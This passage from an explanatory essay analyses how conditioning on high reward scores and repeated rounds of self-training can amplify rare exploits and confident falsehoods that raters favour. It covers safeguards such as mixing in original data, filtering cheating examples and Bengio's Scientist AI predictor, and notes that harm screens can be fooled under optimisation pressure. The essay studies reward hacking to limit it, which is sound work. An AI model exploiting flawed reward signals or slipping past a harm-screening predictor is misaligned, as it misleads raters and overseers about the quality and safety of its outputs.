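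Another remedy is to hand some decisions to a human. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that is designed to underestimate the probability of every action and use the leftover probability to let a human choose instead. It does this less often as it learns. If an event would have been very unlikely with the human in charge throughout, the paper bounds its probability with the imitator in charge. The method isn't offline, because a human must be available, and its exact form takes too much computation to run.

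### Useful scores may lie beyond the data

The third premise also limits what a model can achieve. Marks expects his agents to reach the upper end of human performance but not go far beyond it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* puts the limit a little higher for models that predict people instead of merely imitating them. Such a model could predict the work of someone more skilled than anyone in its data, if the developer specifies conditions under which that person would exist. But it still couldn't produce anything that no conceivable human could.

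For many useful tasks, it is enough to reliably match the best examples in the data. A programmer who always worked as well as they do on their best tenth of days would be very valuable. But if developers want a design or a company unlike any before, the data contain no examples of success, and competition will tempt them to request higher scores. The limit on harm weakens quickly as the requested score becomes rarer. Conditioning on a score that one output in a million reaches can make an exploit a million times as likely.

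Researchers who prefer conditioning to RLHF have themselves pointed out that the problem lies in the policies that get the highest scores, whichever method finds them. If exploits earn most of the extreme scores, a perfect sampler conditioned on such a score will return mostly exploits, as a reinforcement learner would.

Dividing a task into steps doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a developer conditions each of 20 steps on the top tenth of possible continuations. Each request is modest, but the reference model's probability of writing the finished plan may be only $10^{-20}$. The tenfold limits also multiply, so the limit for the whole plan is $10^{20}$, which is too large to be useful in practice.

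### Raters fooled inside the normal range

Asking for only a moderately high reward doesn't help if the surrogate is wrong about ordinary answers. Suppose 3% of a model's answers are confident falsehoods, and raters like these answers so much that they all score in the top tenth. Conditioning on the top tenth then raises the share of falsehoods to 30%. This can happen without any extrapolation, even if the trained model reproduces the data perfectly.

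A surrogate can make errors even when its training labels are correct. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, stronger selection sometimes lowered the gold reward even though the surrogates had learned from correct labels, and the problem was worse with less training data.

Mistakes in the normal range are common enough to find, which is one advantage of staying there. Among 300 ordinary answers, a developer would expect nine confident falsehoods, and a rater with time to check the facts could catch them and correct the labels. An exploit that occurs once in a million answers would almost certainly escape such a check. Relabelling can't help if even careful experts prefer the false answer.

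### Repeated rounds

Marks proposes going beyond human performance by repeatedly adding the agent's own attempts and their scores to the dataset and continuing to train on it. Marks favours requesting a fixed percentile of past scores, such as the 95th, so that the target rises as the agent improves. Each request is then modest compared with the latest data, but the data keep changing.

In a simple version, developers keep the top tenth of a model's answers, retrain the model on them, and repeat. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is an exploit that the surrogate always ranks high enough to be kept. Its share of the model's answers can grow tenfold each round, from 0.01% to 100% after four rounds, without any round breaking the limit on harm. If developers kept only the top 5%, the exploit's share would reach 80% after three rounds.

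Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse a gentler form of selection in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A model generates $K$ outputs, and a person picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. The next model trains on the chosen outputs. They prove that each round multiplies an output's probability by less than $K$, and that over many rounds the model converges on the outputs with the highest reward. When $K$ is very large, $t$ rounds have the same result as RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$.

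Repeated conditioning is therefore another way to lower the temperature. In the earlier example with five kinds of answer, a second round raises the probability of the worthless answer E from 3.1% to 85%, and a third raises it to 99.8%.

A reward that seems neutral can still make a generator favour some kinds of output over others, as an image experiment by Ferbach and colleagues shows. In each round, they generated 50,000 small pictures, selected 2,500, and retrained the generator. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes, as expected. When they instead rewarded confidence in any of the ten categories, the average reward rose steadily, but some categories became more common at the expense of others because the classifier was more confident about pictures in those categories.

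*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the convergence result to people with different preferences. However, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that if malicious selection runs against what users want, their expected reward may oscillate or move away from its maximum.

**Keeping the original data.** Marks suggests several safeguards. People could keep giving feedback on new behaviour, developers could slow the rate at which behaviour changes, and a fixed share of the training data, such as half, could always come from the original human recordings. The effect of original data on the exploit is easy to calculate. Let $s$ be the share of training data that comes from the selected tenth, and $p_t$ the exploit's probability after $t$ rounds. While $p_t$ is below 10%,

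$$p_{t+1} = (1 - s)\,p_0 + 10\,s\,p_t.$$

| Round | Selected answers only | Half original data | 95% original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.015% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.28% | 0.017% |
| 3 | 10% | 1.4% | 0.018% |
| 4 | 100% | 7.0% | 0.018% |
| 5 | 100% | 35% | 0.019% |
| 6 | 100% | 50% | 0.019% |

Keeping half the data original only delays the exploit, which still multiplies by about five each round. The final 50% is also misleadingly low, because every answer will be an exploit if the developer asks this model for a score in its top tenth.

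Growth stops only if the selected share is below one tenth. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the KL divergence from the original distribution stays bounded if the selected share is less than $1/K$. Under this condition, good behaviour also spreads slowly. At 95% original data, no answer, good or bad, becomes more than 1.9 times as likely as it was at the start. The condition may be stricter than necessary for ordinary rewards. In the image experiment, a selected share of one third kept the ten categories roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

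Marks expects a new deceptive strategy to appear only occasionally at first, because the model assigns it a low probability, which would give people time to penalise it between rounds. In the version without original data, a check of 300 answers has a 26% chance of including the exploit after one round and a 95% chance after two, when the exploit still makes up only 1% of answers. This delay helps only if raters can recognise the exploit, since otherwise it gives them more chances to approve it.

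*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model. Overoptimisation decreased as the surrogate improved each round, but the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some overoptimisation remained. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was the most robust choice, though it limited how far the model could improve. This robustness makes sense, since a restart prevents the language model from carrying one round's exploits into the next.

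Cautious offline training doesn't guarantee safer online optimisation later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that models trained offline with a stronger penalty for departing from the reference model showed more reward hacking when they later optimised a learned reward online. The paper attributes this to cautious training making the answers less varied, which left later training with fewer ways to make real improvements and concentrated it on the reward model's blind spots.

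Removing exploits from the training data looks more promising. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used a test environment with a deliberate loophole. When the researchers removed every example of cheating from the fine-tuning data, cheating stayed near zero throughout later reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78. This required knowing which examples were cheating, which is easy in a test environment but hard for persuasive text. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) instead uses a detector to filter out suspicious answers. Fine-tuning on the remaining answers reduced hacking and improved true performance, but the detector is itself a surrogate, and over many rounds selection would favour exploits that it misses.

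### Predictors without goals

Bengio and colleagues propose a related but more ambitious design called Scientist AI, built around a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. They distinguish a system that predicts what agents will do, including how they will deceive, from an agent that chooses its predictions to bring about an outcome.

Two features of training should keep the predictor from becoming an agent. First, the training data label most text as claims, so "the author wrote that the drug works" is an observation, while "the drug works" is a hypothesis with a probability. Second, training never rewards the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. When the predictor is in use, separate software withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted probability of a specified harm too much compared with saying nothing.

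The safety argument concerns harms that would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. Among all the predictors with a given training loss, very few should make exactly the errors that lead to such a harm, and training has no signal that would favour them. The main theorem states that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R,$$

where $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, before training favours some over others, and $C$ limits how much training can increase that fraction. If $R$ were one in a billion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both numbers to be small, but the strength of the guarantee depends on values that nobody has measured for a working system.

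A generator trained once on a fixed set of scored outputs has part of this protection, because its later successes and failures don't affect its training. It loses that protection when developers select some of its outputs and train on them. Another problem is that a high rating shows only that a rater approved of an answer, so a model conditioned on ratings learns what raters approve of. Scientist AI's distinction between claims and facts is meant to solve this by treating the rating as evidence about whether the answer is good. It's unclear how well this would work, because the paper sets requirements for the software that separates claims from facts but doesn't supply it.

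The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, misuse by people, or queries designed to fool the predictor. The last exclusion matters when this design is used as a safety check. If an optimiser proposes thousands of plans and the predictor screens them for harm, the search may find plans whose harm the predictor underestimates. This can happen even if the predictor has no goals, because its estimate of harm is a surrogate under optimisation pressure.

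### Average quality and rare severe harm

A method can improve the average answer while making severe harm more common. Suppose one answer in a million causes severe harm, which counts as a loss of 1,000 points, and conditioning on the top tenth raises the average score of all other answers from 5 to 6. If severe harm becomes ten times as common, it lowers the overall average by only 0.01, to 5.99. But a service that gives ten million answers a day would go from 10 severe cases a day to 100.

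The guarantees for these methods cover different things:

| Guarantee | What it limits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on a top fraction | How much more common any harm becomes | Exact sampling, and harm that is rare to begin with |
| Original data in every round | The same, over many rounds | A selected share below $1/K$ |
| An imitator that asks for help | The probability of events that are rare under human control | A safe person on call |
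| A chi-squared limit | The part of the average surrogate reward that comes from errors | A known limit on the surrogate's typical error |
| The bound for return-conditioned agents | The shortfall in average return | Nearly predictable results, and a return that is common in the data |
| The bound for Scientist AI | The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor | Harm that needs coordinated or very large errors |

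The guarantees about averages may be enough for a writing assistant, since a bad paragraph is easy to delete. The limits on rare harm matter more for a system that can move money or operate machinery. All of these limits depend on the reference model or human demonstrator being safe, because staying close to a dangerous one doesn't help.

Average reward is also much easier to test than the rate of rare, severe harm. About 400 scored answers are enough to estimate the average reward to within a tenth of a standard deviation. To show with 95% confidence that severe harm occurs less than once in 100,000 answers, a developer would need about 300,000 answers without any severe harm. People can't carefully read that many, so an automatic judge would have to screen them, and the result would be only as reliable as the judge.
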